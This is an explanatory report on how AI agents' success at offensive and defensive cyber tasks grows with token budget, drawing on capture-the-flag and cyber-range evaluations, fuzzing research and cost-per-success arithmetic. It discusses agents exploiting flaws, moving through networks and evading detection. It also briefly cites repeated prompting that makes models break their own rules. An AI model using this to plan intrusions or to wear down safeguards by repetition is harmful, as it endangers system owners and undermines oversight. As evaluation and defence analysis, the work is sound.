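# Whether computer security work can be bought with AI reasoning budget

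## Security work and the price of an AI attempt

Computer security is the work of protecting computer systems from intruders, and it includes breaking into systems with permission to find their weak points. Attackers and defenders therefore share many skills, which take a long time to learn. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, grades its security exercises by the experience a person would need to solve them. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the easiest exercises suit someone with a technical background and little knowledge of security, and the hardest require at least ten years in the field.

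Language models can now do part of security work, and they often do more of it when their operators let them use more tokens, the units of text that a model reads or writes and that its developer charges for. This raises the question of how much security work, for attack or defence, operators can buy by paying for more computation.

### What attackers and defenders do

An attack usually starts from a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they shouldn't be able to do. The attacker may search for a new vulnerability or pick a known one that the victim hasn't fixed. A flaw is called a zero-day if the people who could fix it don't know about it. The attacker then needs an exploit, a program or sequence of actions that uses the flaw. Building an exploit takes separate work, because many flaws crash a program without giving anyone control of it.

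The attacker enters the network with a working exploit or just a stolen password. The first machine seldom holds anything valuable, so the attacker explores, collects more passwords or keys, and moves from machine to machine towards the data or controls that matter. Defenders may be watching throughout, so the attacker has to stay unnoticed or finish before they react.

A model can be good at some of these steps and poor at others. Irregular, a company that tests the security abilities of AI models, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra short exercises of each kind. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives average scores of 100% for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, 100% for simulated network attacks, and 52% for evasion. Tests also tend to cover only part of the sequence. A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained exercise in which the solver exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden string.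 A cyber range is a simulated network for attacks of many steps. In AISI's ranges, the attacker starts with access to the network, and mostly nobody is defending it. A real attacker would also have to get in first and avoid or outpace a security team, according to AISI, which Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

Defenders begin with the same search for flaws as attackers, though they can usually read the source code and have no need to hide. They then triage the reported flaws, deciding which are real and which matter most. Someone must then write a patch, check that it breaks nothing else, and install it on every affected machine. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara built an automated system, Artiphishell, to find, reproduce and patch flaws for a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. According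 to UC Santa Barbara's *Open AI 10 Billion Tokens*, the team used more than 10 billion tokens over two years.

No organisation finds and patches every vulnerability, so defenders also monitor. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for signs of attack and investigates the alerts. Unlike a search through one program, this work never ends, so its costs keep recurring. SecurityWeek estimates that classifying one alert takes perhaps 1,000 tokens. That costs about a third of a cent at $3 per million input tokens, the price it gives for one mid-range model. The defender pays this for every alert, and more for those that need a proper investigation.

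### How an agent spends tokens

A token is a little shorter than an average English word. *Pricing*, Anthropic's price list for its Claude models, estimates that an average web page is 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF form is 125,000. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an AI uses roughly thousands of tokens on a security task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. Processing these tokens takes inference compute, also called test-time compute, which is the computation used to run a trained model rather than to train it.

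Totals get that large because the model works as an agent, in a loop. After receiving the task, it writes a command, reads the result and writes the next command until it succeeds, gives up or reaches a limit. The software around the model, called the scaffold, gives it tools, memory and instructions, runs its commands and returns their output. A simple scaffold may offer little more than a command line and a text editor.

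Between one step and the next the model itself remembers nothing. The scaffold has to send the history again each time, so the agent pays to re-read its own past at every step. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history. After 270 steps the history is 540,000 tokens long, but the model has by then processed

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 270) ≈ 73 million tokens.

Nearly all of that token count is re-read history. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of how agents perform over long runs, includes this history in its count, along with all other input and output. Leaving it out would give a much smaller number. For long runs the two counts grow in proportion, so on a logarithmic scale a curve of performance against tokens keeps its shape and only shifts sideways. Still, a figure such as "50 million tokens" is hard to interpret without knowing which count it uses.

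The history can grow only as far as the model's context window, the most text it can take into account at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model's window as 1,050,000 tokens. To let a run continue past this limit, scaffolds use context compaction, which replaces old history with something shorter, usually a summary. AISI's testing software does this by default when the input reaches 90% of the window. According to AISI's *Compaction*, the model writes down the task, the current state, the important discoveries and the next steps, then continues from there. The software can also delete old command output, drop the oldest messages, or prompt the agent to save notes to files before the history is shortened.

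Compaction can improve an agent's results in security work, even though it loses information and a detail from hour one can matter in hour ten. *CyberFactory* (2026), a project that trains models on security tasks, compared compaction with keeping the full history and with cutting off old text, using the same scaffold and time limit. With compaction, the agent solved 58.1% of tasks on a single try, more than with either alternative. On tasks that took over 40 tool interactions, compaction raised success by 8.5 percentage points, and failures from running out of context fell by 11.7 points. So an agent's scaffold causes some of the failures that seem to come from limits on its ability.

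Testers normally stop an agent at a token budget, the most tokens it may use on one attempt. AISI has used budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens on its capture-the-flag tasks and allows 100 million on a cyber range. Irregular has limited the number of turns, or passes through the agent's loop. Under either limit, an agent that fails may have been stuck for hours or one step from finishing, and a reader cannot tell which from the score alone.

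An operator can also spend the same total number of tokens serially or in parallel. Serial spending puts them all into one long attempt, which leaves the agent room to explore, notice mistakes and build on what it has found. Parallel spending splits them over many separate attempts, such as ten of 10 million tokens instead of one of 100 million. Each attempt starts fresh, which helps if the agent tends to commit early to a wrong idea, but none of them can finish a task that needs 30 million tokens of continuous work.

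### What a run costs

Developers charge different prices for different kinds of token. Input is what the model reads and output is what it writes, including its reasoning. Cached input is text that the developer's servers have processed recently and kept, so that reading it again takes little computation. In an agent's run most of the re-read history falls under this heading. OpenAI gives the formula, with token counts in millions:

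cost = (input × input price) + (cached input × cached price) + (output × output price)

A setting for more reasoning effort leaves the prices alone and raises the bill by using more tokens.

In a recent test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, the median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or about $2.30 per million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists the three prices, and the table applies each of them to the whole run to show how far apart they are.

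| If all 73.1 million tokens were | Price per million | The run would cost |
|---|---|---|
| cached input | $0.40 | $29 |
| new input | $8 | $585 |
| output | $40 | $2,924 |
| the actual mix | about $2.30 | $168 |

Pricing the whole budget as output gives a maximum cost about 17 times the actual bill. If AISI's figure reflects OpenAI's standard prices, at least three quarters of the tokens must have been cached input and under 5% output, because otherwise the average price would exceed $2.30. These shares are approximate, since the median cost and the median token count may come from different runs. Most of the tokens the operator paid for came from the agent re-reading its own notes and the output of its commands.

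The ceiling has caused confusion before. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access Anthropic model, had completed a simulated attack on a corporate network with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, an essay arguing that security was becoming a contest of spending, put the cost at $12,500 an attempt. Crosley (2026), in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, traced that figure to applying the model's output price, $125 per million tokens, to every token in the budget. AISI later published costs of about $85 for runs of that size with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token, so a comparable figure for it is about $425, and Crosley also estimates a few hundred dollars.

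Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, were cheaper still in AISI's comparison, at an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, based on their developers' advertised prices. A token budget is therefore a poor guide to cost. Even within its main range, OpenAI charged 100 times as much per token for its most expensive GPT-6 model as for its cheapest in September 2026.

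However, none of the four models in that comparison finished the simulated attack. The $1.19 paid for an attempt that stalled early. An attacker who wants a result has to consider the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number that succeeded. The token price also excludes the time of whoever chose the target, set up the scaffold and read the output.

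### Two meanings of "can be bought"

The claim that tokens can buy security work can mean that a given model succeeds more often when its operator spends more, or that spending alone is enough, so that somebody with money and no security skill can get the work done. The sections below test both claims, because either could be true without the other. A model might solve a task unaided for a few dollars and gain nothing from a larger budget, or a larger budget might help a great deal, but only after an expert has picked the target and given the agent a promising approach.

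Testing whether spending raises success is fairly simple. Researchers hold the model and the tasks fixed, raise the budget, and plot whether the share of tasks solved keeps climbing or flattens out. Testing whether spending can replace a skilled person is harder, because experts have usually prepared the test. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and adds that this required "no specific technical sophistication from the operator". That is surely right about the extra 90 million tokens, since anyone can raise a limit. It is less informative about the rest of the operation, because specialists had built the network, put weaknesses in it and placed the agent inside.

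OpenAI uses a stricter standard. It rates a model's security abilities as "Critical", the level above "High", if the model can either find and exploit zero-days in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Neither condition allows a skilled person to help with the work itself. The Zero Energy agents came near the second condition, as they received an objective and no further guidance, but Help Net Security notes that the developer's safeguards were off and no security team was responding. AISI also did not measure how much an expert's guidance would have improved the models' results.

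For defenders, a small token budget can already pay for finding a vulnerability, but not for all the work of a security review. AISI ran several models against its own research platform, and one of them found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data by chaining five steps. AISI says the search cost less than £150 in tokens, and that routine review would probably have missed the path. The whole project, which also included a review of the platform's code, used under £1,000 of tokens. Crosley reports that in the code review, separating the important findings from the noise took the judgement of AISI's most experienced engineers.

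## Why more computation can find more flaws

The simplest way to spend more on a security task is to let an agent try it again. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When attempts are independent, their failure probabilities multiply, so the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose an agent finds a certain flaw in 2% of its attempts. Ten attempts then have an 18% chance of finding it, 50 attempts about 64%, 100 attempts 87%, and 228 attempts 99%. If its chance of success per attempt is zero, a larger budget won't help it find the flaw.

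In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from various language models. On a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one answer each and 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models solved none. Ten thousand failures on a problem make it unlikely that a model's chance of solving it on each attempt is above 0.03%, but they can't show that the chance is zero.

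### Attempts that share a blind spot

Repeated attempts by one model use the same training, instructions and tools, and differ only in the random choices the model makes while generating text. A model that misreads a piece of code once will therefore probably misread it again. When the operator knows only an average success rate, ten attempts by one model are less likely to find a flaw than the formula suggests.

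Attempts at a single task still behave like tosses of one weighted coin, but the operator doesn't know p, the chance of success, and each failure is evidence that p is low. Suppose half the tasks have p = 4% and the other half have p = 0. The average is 2%, as before, but 50 attempts per task solve about 44% of the tasks, compared with 64% if every task had p = 2%. After 50 failures on one task, the estimated chance that the next attempt works falls from 2% to under 0.5%.

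*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that putting an average success rate into the formula always overestimates the result when tasks differ in difficulty. The overestimate can be large. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, Brown and colleagues' model solved 15.9% with one attempt. From that rate, the formula predicts near-certain success on every issue after 250 attempts, but the model solved only 56%.

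The operator's choices also change p. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, the security researcher Sean Heelan (2025) describes running OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on Linux kernel code containing a flaw he already knew about. Eight runs found it. When he supplied more of the code, only one run in 100 found it, though another found a similar flaw he hadn't known about. At those rates, ten runs would have a 57% chance of finding the known flaw in the smaller amount of code and a 10% chance in the larger amount.

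### Why success curves look straight

A larger budget can also let each attempt run longer, and the gain then depends on how many tokens each task requires. Suppose these requirements are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, so that as many tasks need between 100,000 and 200,000 tokens as need between 50 million and 100 million. The range spans a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings, so each doubling of the budget adds about 10 percentage points to the share of tasks solved. A budget of 1 million tokens is enough for a third of the tasks, and 10 million is enough for two thirds. This relationship is called log-linear because the share of tasks solved forms a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the budget.

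The return per dollar falls all the way along that line. Going from 100,000 to 200,000 tokens adds 10 points for at most 100,000 extra tokens per task. Going from 50 million to 100 million adds the same 10 points for up to 50 million extra tokens, 500 times as many. At $2.30 per million tokens, the average price in the Zero Energy run, those steps cost up to 23 cents and $115 per task. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) warns that readers often mistake such a line for steady progress, when the cost of each further gain is growing exponentially. The line must also flatten at both ends, since no system can solve fewer than 0% or more than 100% of its tasks, so the full curve is S-shaped and the straight part is its middle.

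The slope depends on the tasks as well as on the model. If the same number of tasks needed between 1 million and 10 million tokens, each doubling in that range would add 30 points. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports roughly equal gains per doubling on its own exercises, but the same agent could have a steeper or flatter slope on different ones.

Researchers see something close to an even spread surprisingly often, though nothing guarantees it. Brown and colleagues found nearly log-linear growth over several orders of magnitude on many of their tasks. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained this slow growth in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. On any single problem, the chance of having no solution shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula requires, but the average over many problems shrinks far more slowly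 because the hardest ones remain.

If p, the chance that one attempt solves a given problem, is 50% for every problem, nine attempts leave 0.2% of them unsolved. If p instead varies evenly between 0 and 1, the average is the same, but the unsolved share after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so nine attempts leave 10% and 99 attempts leave 1%. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the unsolved share falls like k^(−b) when the density of problems near p = 0 follows p^(b−1). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. When b is smaller, more problems are nearly hopeless and progress is slower. As b approaches zero, the density approaches 1/p, which is an even spread on a logarithmic scale, and the solved share again rises in a straight line with the logarithm of k.

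The same reasoning explains why success against one model, Llama 3 8B, rose faster than any power law when researchers repeatedly tried to make models break their own rules. Every prompt worked against it within the sampling budget, so no group of nearly hopeless prompts slowed the rise in the average success rate. Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on mathematics problems and these rule-breaking prompts, but not on hacking tasks, where an attempt may involve hundreds of dependent steps.

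*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) models long attempts as a partly random walk through a network of skills, and also derives accuracy that rises linearly with the logarithm of computation. In this theory, whether one long chain of reasoning works better than many separate ones depends on the difficulty of the task and the AI model's ability. A log-linear curve could therefore come from an agent that builds on its earlier reasoning or from one that only makes repeated attempts. Forethought makes a similar point about OpenAI's early reasoning models, whose published charts were not enough to determine how much the models improved on brute force.

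### Cost per success

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and costs c dollars, an operator who keeps trying until one works needs 1/p attempts on average, at an expected cost of c/p. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* gives the example of a cryptography exercise that a model solved in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 a run, or $224 per success. Many criminals could afford that, even though the success rate makes the model look almost incapable. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), an economic framework for comparing language models, uses the same ratio, which becomes infinite when p is zero.

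Cost per success should fall and then rise as the budget for each attempt grows. With a very small budget, the operator pays for many attempts that run out of tokens before they can finish. Failures become expensive when the budget is very large because, as AISI explains, the extra tokens go to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake, followed a fruitless path or met a problem it can't solve at all.

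The evenly spread tasks from above show the dip. The table assumes one attempt per task, a price of $2.30 per million tokens, and an agent that stops only when it succeeds or runs out of budget.

| Budget per attempt (tokens) | Tasks solved | Average tokens used | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | 3% | 120,000 | $10.43 |
| 300,000 | 16% | 281,000 | $4.07 |
| 1 million | 33% | 797,000 | $5.50 |
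| 10 million | 67% | 4.8 million | $16.44 |
| 100 million | 100% | 14.5 million | $33.26 |

With the smallest reasoning budget, the AI solves only 16% of the tasks, and they are the easy ones. That is useful to an attacker who has thousands of possible targets and doesn't care which one they break into, but not to someone who needs one particular hard task done.

The average cost per success also understates the cost of the additional successes gained by raising a budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks. When the spending cap for DeepSeek v4 Flash rose from $0.80 to $2.10 per task, its average cost per success rose from $1.03 to $1.45. Dividing the additional spending by the additional successes gives about $4.60 for each task the model solved only under the higher cap.

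Computer scientists have proved that there is a best time to stop a randomised algorithm and restart it, provided the distribution of its running times is known. Someone running an agent against unfamiliar software seldom knows this distribution and has to estimate the best restart time from earlier runs.

The scaffold can matter more than the budget. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on the same ten vulnerability-discovery tasks in three scaffolds. One scaffold solved all ten for $8.58 in total. Another solved five for $49.34, which is more than 11 times the cost per success. Each scaffold attempted each task only once, so the exact ratio is uncertain. The weaker scaffolds simply cut off old history, which Lu and colleagues suggest may have forced the agent to repeat its analysis. If so, much of the extra money was spent on repeated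 work.

### What fuzzing showed before language models

Software testers were using computation to find flaws long before agents could do it. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs, often small changes to earlier ones, and records those that make it crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for about a thousand open-source projects, according to *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026). Fuzzing shows unusually clearly how discovery grows with spending, because a crash automatically verifies a finding and more machines can test more inputs per minute.

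*Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) analysed more than four CPU-years of fuzzing on almost 300 programs and found that twice as many machines can find the same flaws in half the time. By its calculation, 512 machines would take less than a minute to expose flaws that took one machine five hours and 40 minutes. But finding new flaws in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines for each additional flaw.

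They illustrate this with an imaginary case. Google runs its fuzzers on 25,000 machines, and they have stopped finding flaws. It then uses 100 times as many machines for a month, finds five critical flaws and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 100 times as many machines again, or 250 million, to find five more in a month, and might find fewer.

The explanation is the repeated-attempt formula, added up over all the flaws in a program. If a random input triggers flaw i with probability p_i, the expected number of flaws found after n inputs is

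Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

Each flaw goes from almost certainly hidden to almost certainly found as n passes roughly 1/p_i. If every flaw is half as likely to turn up as the one before it, each doubling of n uncovers about one more. Spending must then grow exponentially for the number of flaws found to grow linearly.

This depends on some flaws being much easier to hit than others. Böhme and Falk note that the law fails if all flaws are equally easy to hit or if only one is left. They also assume that machines coordinate without overhead. They simulated the larger fleets by compressing the timestamps of recorded runs, so real overhead would be higher. Their mathematical analysis covers only fuzzers whose chance of hitting a given flaw never changes, but the two fuzzers they measured learn from earlier inputs. They mostly measured code coverage or crashes, and their direct counts of vulnerabilities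 come from 25 programs with known flaws.

Individual programs departed from the law in both directions. On the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines would have covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight. On the library libxml2, coverage jumped unexpectedly, and a three-month run showed two phases of steady growth. A search that seems exhausted may not have reached the next part of the program. For the same reason, a defender can conclude little from a long run without a discovery. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) points out that ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching two samples and counting the overlap, but that this method fails for fuzzing. It can be unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw, and the samples aren't statistically independent.

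The most complete search also takes a lot of computing time. *Raise or Check?* (2026) compared rules for deciding how many extra days to fuzz a project. The rule that most often caught a flaw used about 680 days of fuzzing per vulnerability, compared with 92 for the most efficient rule.

Practitioners who read Böhme and Falk's results replied that the difficulty of finding a flaw isn't fixed. A fuzzer that understands a program's input format can reach code that purely random input would almost never reach, and one practitioner thought such improvements could cut the computation needed by orders of magnitude. This is the main reason not to apply the law directly to agents. An agent can read the source code, guess where a flaw might be and test for it, which raises p for some flaws that a fuzzer would practically never hit.

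In the mathematical models in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), the discovery rate of simple fuzzers drops to zero within months, while more creative searchers still find flaws in the same software ten years later. Public records from 2026 are consistent with this. *SoK* (2026), a review with authors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, found that reports of severe flaws that had survived for a decade or more in widely used code were several times more common than before. Diminishing returns probably still apply to any one agent, but they start over with a better searcher.

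### When tokens can be traded for results

Fuzzing works because a machine can search without help and detect when it has found something. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan sets out two similar conditions for getting more security work done by using more tokens. An agent must have suitable tools and be able to search for solutions by itself, making sensible decisions as it goes. It must also have a fast, accurate way to verify its solutions without a human. When both conditions hold, he expects an organisation's output to depend on how many tokens it can use rather than how many hackers it employs.

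In Brown and colleagues' mathematics results, the benefit of extra computation depended heavily on the verifier. When the number of answers per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when the system had to pick one answer by majority vote or with a scoring model, the largest improvement in the share answered correctly was from 40.5% to 41.4%, because these methods mostly failed to pick out the additional correct answers.

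Heelan also considers whether the agent can search offline and use the finished solution later, which matters most for attackers. An agent working on its own copy of a program can fail a thousand times and use up only tokens, but inside somebody else's network, one wrong move may get it noticed and removed. Heelan applies this to attacks, and the table extends all three tests to defence.

| Step | Can an agent search alone? | Is there a fast, accurate verifier? | Can it search offline? |
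|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Yes, if it has the program | For crashes, yes; for other flaws, sometimes | Yes |
| Building an exploit | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a copy of the target |
| Entering a network | Partly | Yes | Preparation only |
| Moving between machines | Yes, once inside | For access, yes; for going unnoticed, no | No |
| Staying hidden and taking data | Partly | No | No |
| Triage of reported flaws | Yes | Only if the flaw can be reproduced | Yes |
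| Writing a patch | Yes | Partly, through tests | Yes |
| Installing a patch | There is little to search for | Problems may appear late | Partly, on test machines |
| Investigating alerts | Yes, in the logs | Seldom | Partly, while the attacker may still be active |

Building an exploit passes all three tests most clearly. A working exploit makes a program do something it normally can't, and a script can check whether that happened. Heelan reached his view after agents wrote more than 40 exploits for a flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter.

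A reported flaw can be checked reliably when a crash or a working demonstration can confirm it. Many flaws never cause a crash, such as a missing permission check that shows one customer another's invoices, and to recognise these the agent has to know what the software was supposed to do. Without a reliable check, more attempts bring more false reports along with the real ones. Heelan's 100 runs of o3 produced 28 false positives alongside the eight correct findings. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) tested several detectors on real projects and found that many of the specialised ones had high false discovery rates, while general-purpose agents raised fewer warnings but still made false ones. *Look Here, Then Decide* describes how small models on a single consumer graphics card found the flaw they were looking for, but reported it among so many false positives that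 the result was usable only after the developers added a check on whether an attacker could reach the suspicious code.

The later steps of an attack are different because failure can end the search. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p, gets the attacker caught with probability d, and otherwise changes nothing. With an unlimited budget, the chance of succeeding before getting caught is

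p / (p + d)

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and a 5% chance of detection that ends the attack, the agent has about a 29% chance of ever succeeding. Spending more tokens raises that chance only if it makes the agent more capable or harder to detect. Without any risk of detection, the same agent would be certain to succeed eventually, given unlimited attempts. Cost per success is misleading when detection can end the attack, and Irregular says it should not be used alone where detection has serious consequences or a failed attempt prevents further tries.

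But the limit applies to each target separately. An attacker who can try ten similar organisations, none of which warns the others, has about a 97% chance of getting into at least one. Detection therefore does much less to stop an attacker who will accept any target than one who wants a particular organisation.

Heelan says his experiments provide less information about these live steps, but that it would be odd if models that can automate programming could never learn them. He suggests watching site reliability engineering, the job of keeping large computer systems running, as an early sign. An agent in that job also works on a live system where a single mistake, such as deleting the main database, can't be undone. When he wrote, he knew of no company that had fully automated the job.

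Defenders can do much of their searching offline, but verifying the answer is harder. A failing test can show that a patch is bad, but passing every test doesn't show that the patch removes the flaw completely or that it will cause no trouble on a customer's machine. Someone investigating alerts may have no check at all, because an unrecognised attack looks the same as no attack. Extra budget also did little for investigation in Kassianik and colleagues' tests on recorded security logs, even though the graders had the answers. Choosing the right searches mattered more than making many of them, and doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending cap from $2.10 to $4.20 per question moved its score from 73.0% to 73.9%.

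More computation helps least with installing fixes, which consists mostly of scheduling, getting permission and waiting. *SoK* found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, while the time from report to fix did not change noticeably. People may still set the pace of repair, or maintainers, perhaps with AI's help, may have fixed twice as many flaws, each as quickly as before.

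## Tests that raise the budget on attack tasks

Practice attacks are the easiest way to test whether a bigger budget helps, because a failed attempt uses up only tokens and a script can check for success. Most of the evidence comes from capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges, and on many of them the success rate was still rising when the agents reached their token limit.

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, May 2025) tested how much an attacker could improve an agent with eight hours on an H100, a graphics processor used in data centres, at an estimated cost of under $36. The agent ran on a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and faced 36 exercises from a contest for high-school students. It solved 58% of them on a single try. The extra computation raised this to over 80%, a relative gain of more than 40%, as long as the attacker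 could reset the target and start again. Part of the gain came from repeated attempts, since the 58% counts only first tries. The most effective use of the computation was to have the model read its last failed attempt and rewrite its own instructions before the next one.

Longer attempts also helped, but with diminishing returns. The agent often got stuck repeating the same command, and long histories overran its context window. AISI describes a similar pattern in most models before November 2025. These models lost track of what they had done and recovered badly from failures, so a larger budget mostly just added cost. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one unnamed model hit its token limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, yet a much larger budget barely improved its success rate. The model probably wasn't making progress when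 the tokens ran out.

### Budgets of up to 50 million tokens

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular reported that newer models could make productive use of 10 to 50 times the budgets that testers usually allowed. Each organisation ran models released before and during November 2025 on part of its private collection of security tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both compacted the agents' history. All the models solved more tasks with larger budgets, but the newer ones gained more.

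Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. That increase is 2.3 doublings, so each doubling added roughly 3.5 percentage points. *AgentXploit* (2026), which tests agents on flaws taken from public vulnerability records and security reports, found a similar gain on different material. Quadrupling the token cap of OpenAI's Codex agent raised its single-try success rate from 38.4% to 45.8%, or 3.7 points per doubling. These gains are modest for the tokens used, but a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded that 8% of AISI's tasks as ones the models couldn't solve.

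The runs were cheap. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Irregular's runs averaged under $1 on easier tasks and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. On difficult tasks, both organisations found that the cost per success fell and then rose as the budget grew, as the theory of repeated attempts predicts.

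Failed runs account for the rise. In an earlier Irregular exercise, the agent had to move between machines and exploit a publicly known flaw. A successful run cost $7.15, but the average run cost $40.18, because most runs failed and failed runs took longer. About one attempt in 24 succeeded, so the cost per success, including failed runs, was $965. Stopping the hopeless runs sooner would have made this much lower.

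The gain from a larger budget also depends on how much a model has already solved. Kassianik and colleagues replayed finished Cybench runs as if each had stopped at 80 cents, then compared the results with those at the full allowance of $2.10. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 55.6% to 74.4%. GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 points because it had solved most of the tasks for less than 80 cents. A small gain can therefore mean either that a model is stuck or that it has few tasks left to solve.

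Extra budget can also raise a score without the agent finding any new idea. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a test of breaking encryption and signature schemes, raised the time limit for Anthropic's Mythos 5 from two hours per task to sixteen. Its wins on the first tier of tasks rose from 42 to 47 of 49. One of the new wins, against the SIKE scheme, took 8.9 hours and used an attack that mathematicians had already published. According to the study, the agent used the extra hours to build and run attacks and gained no new skill in cryptanalysis. Whether a gain comes from new ideas or more working time may not matter to an attacker, but it matters for predicting what a tenfold budget would do on an unsolved problem.

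### Whether the curves had levelled off

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) examined how far performance keeps rising as the token budget grows, using runs that AISI had already collected. Ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, had attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Five models had used up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. Every model made five attempts at each task.

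For each model, they compared the score at the full budget, or cap, with the score at half of it:

growth at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

Dividing the percentage-point gain from one doubling of tokens by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.3) gives the gain per tenfold increase. A curve counted as levelling off if this gain was below 1 point. The curves were still rising for all ten models on the capture-the-flag tasks and for three of the five models on The Last Ones.

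However, a model can pass this measure while gaining almost nothing. A growth rate of 1 point per tenfold increase in budget means a gain of only 0.3 points from the last doubling. With five attempts at each of 71 tasks, a model passes if two of the 355 attempts first succeed between 25 million and 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, one extra step in one of the five attempts is enough. The measure is still good evidence that the curves hadn't gone flat.

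Two models levelled off on The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently because it reached the limit of its ability early in the attack, and Mythos Preview because it had already completed most of the steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that an earlier version of Mythos Preview, tested in April, was still improving at 100 million tokens. The two results are compatible, since McFadyen and colleagues used a newer and stronger version that had fewer steps left to gain.

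Results in other fields were more mixed. The same team ran six models on five benchmarks outside security, this time with fresh runs. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, although the team used only 12 of them. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, rose by 11.9 points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. But on HealthBench, which grades medical answers, every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and raising the budget to 10 million added 0.3 points.

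Scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software-engineering problems, also rose by just 0.3 points when the budget increased from 16 million to 30 million tokens. Most of the gains had come at smaller budgets. AISI reports that performance on SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. AISI thinks that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or missing. This fits the attack tasks well, but it doesn't explain why one software benchmark levelled off before the other.

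In the security runs, the test software also told agents whether they had completed the task, though not how close they were. McFadyen and colleagues measured the value of such feedback only on the other benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model submit further answers added 25.2 points when it was told whether each was right, and 9.3 points when it wasn't. On TerminalBench, which is closer to hacking, the gains were 12.4 and 8.4 points, and the team found no significant effect of feedback on eventual success. This feedback is fairly realistic for a capture-the-flag task, but it wouldn't be in a test of avoiding detection.

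### One long attempt or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared serial and parallel use of the budget, but again only outside security. For each benchmark, they either gave the largest budget to one attempt or split it equally among ten. They counted the ten attempts as a success if any one of them was right, which assumes that somebody can recognise the right answer.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total tokens at which ten attempts overtake one |
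|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
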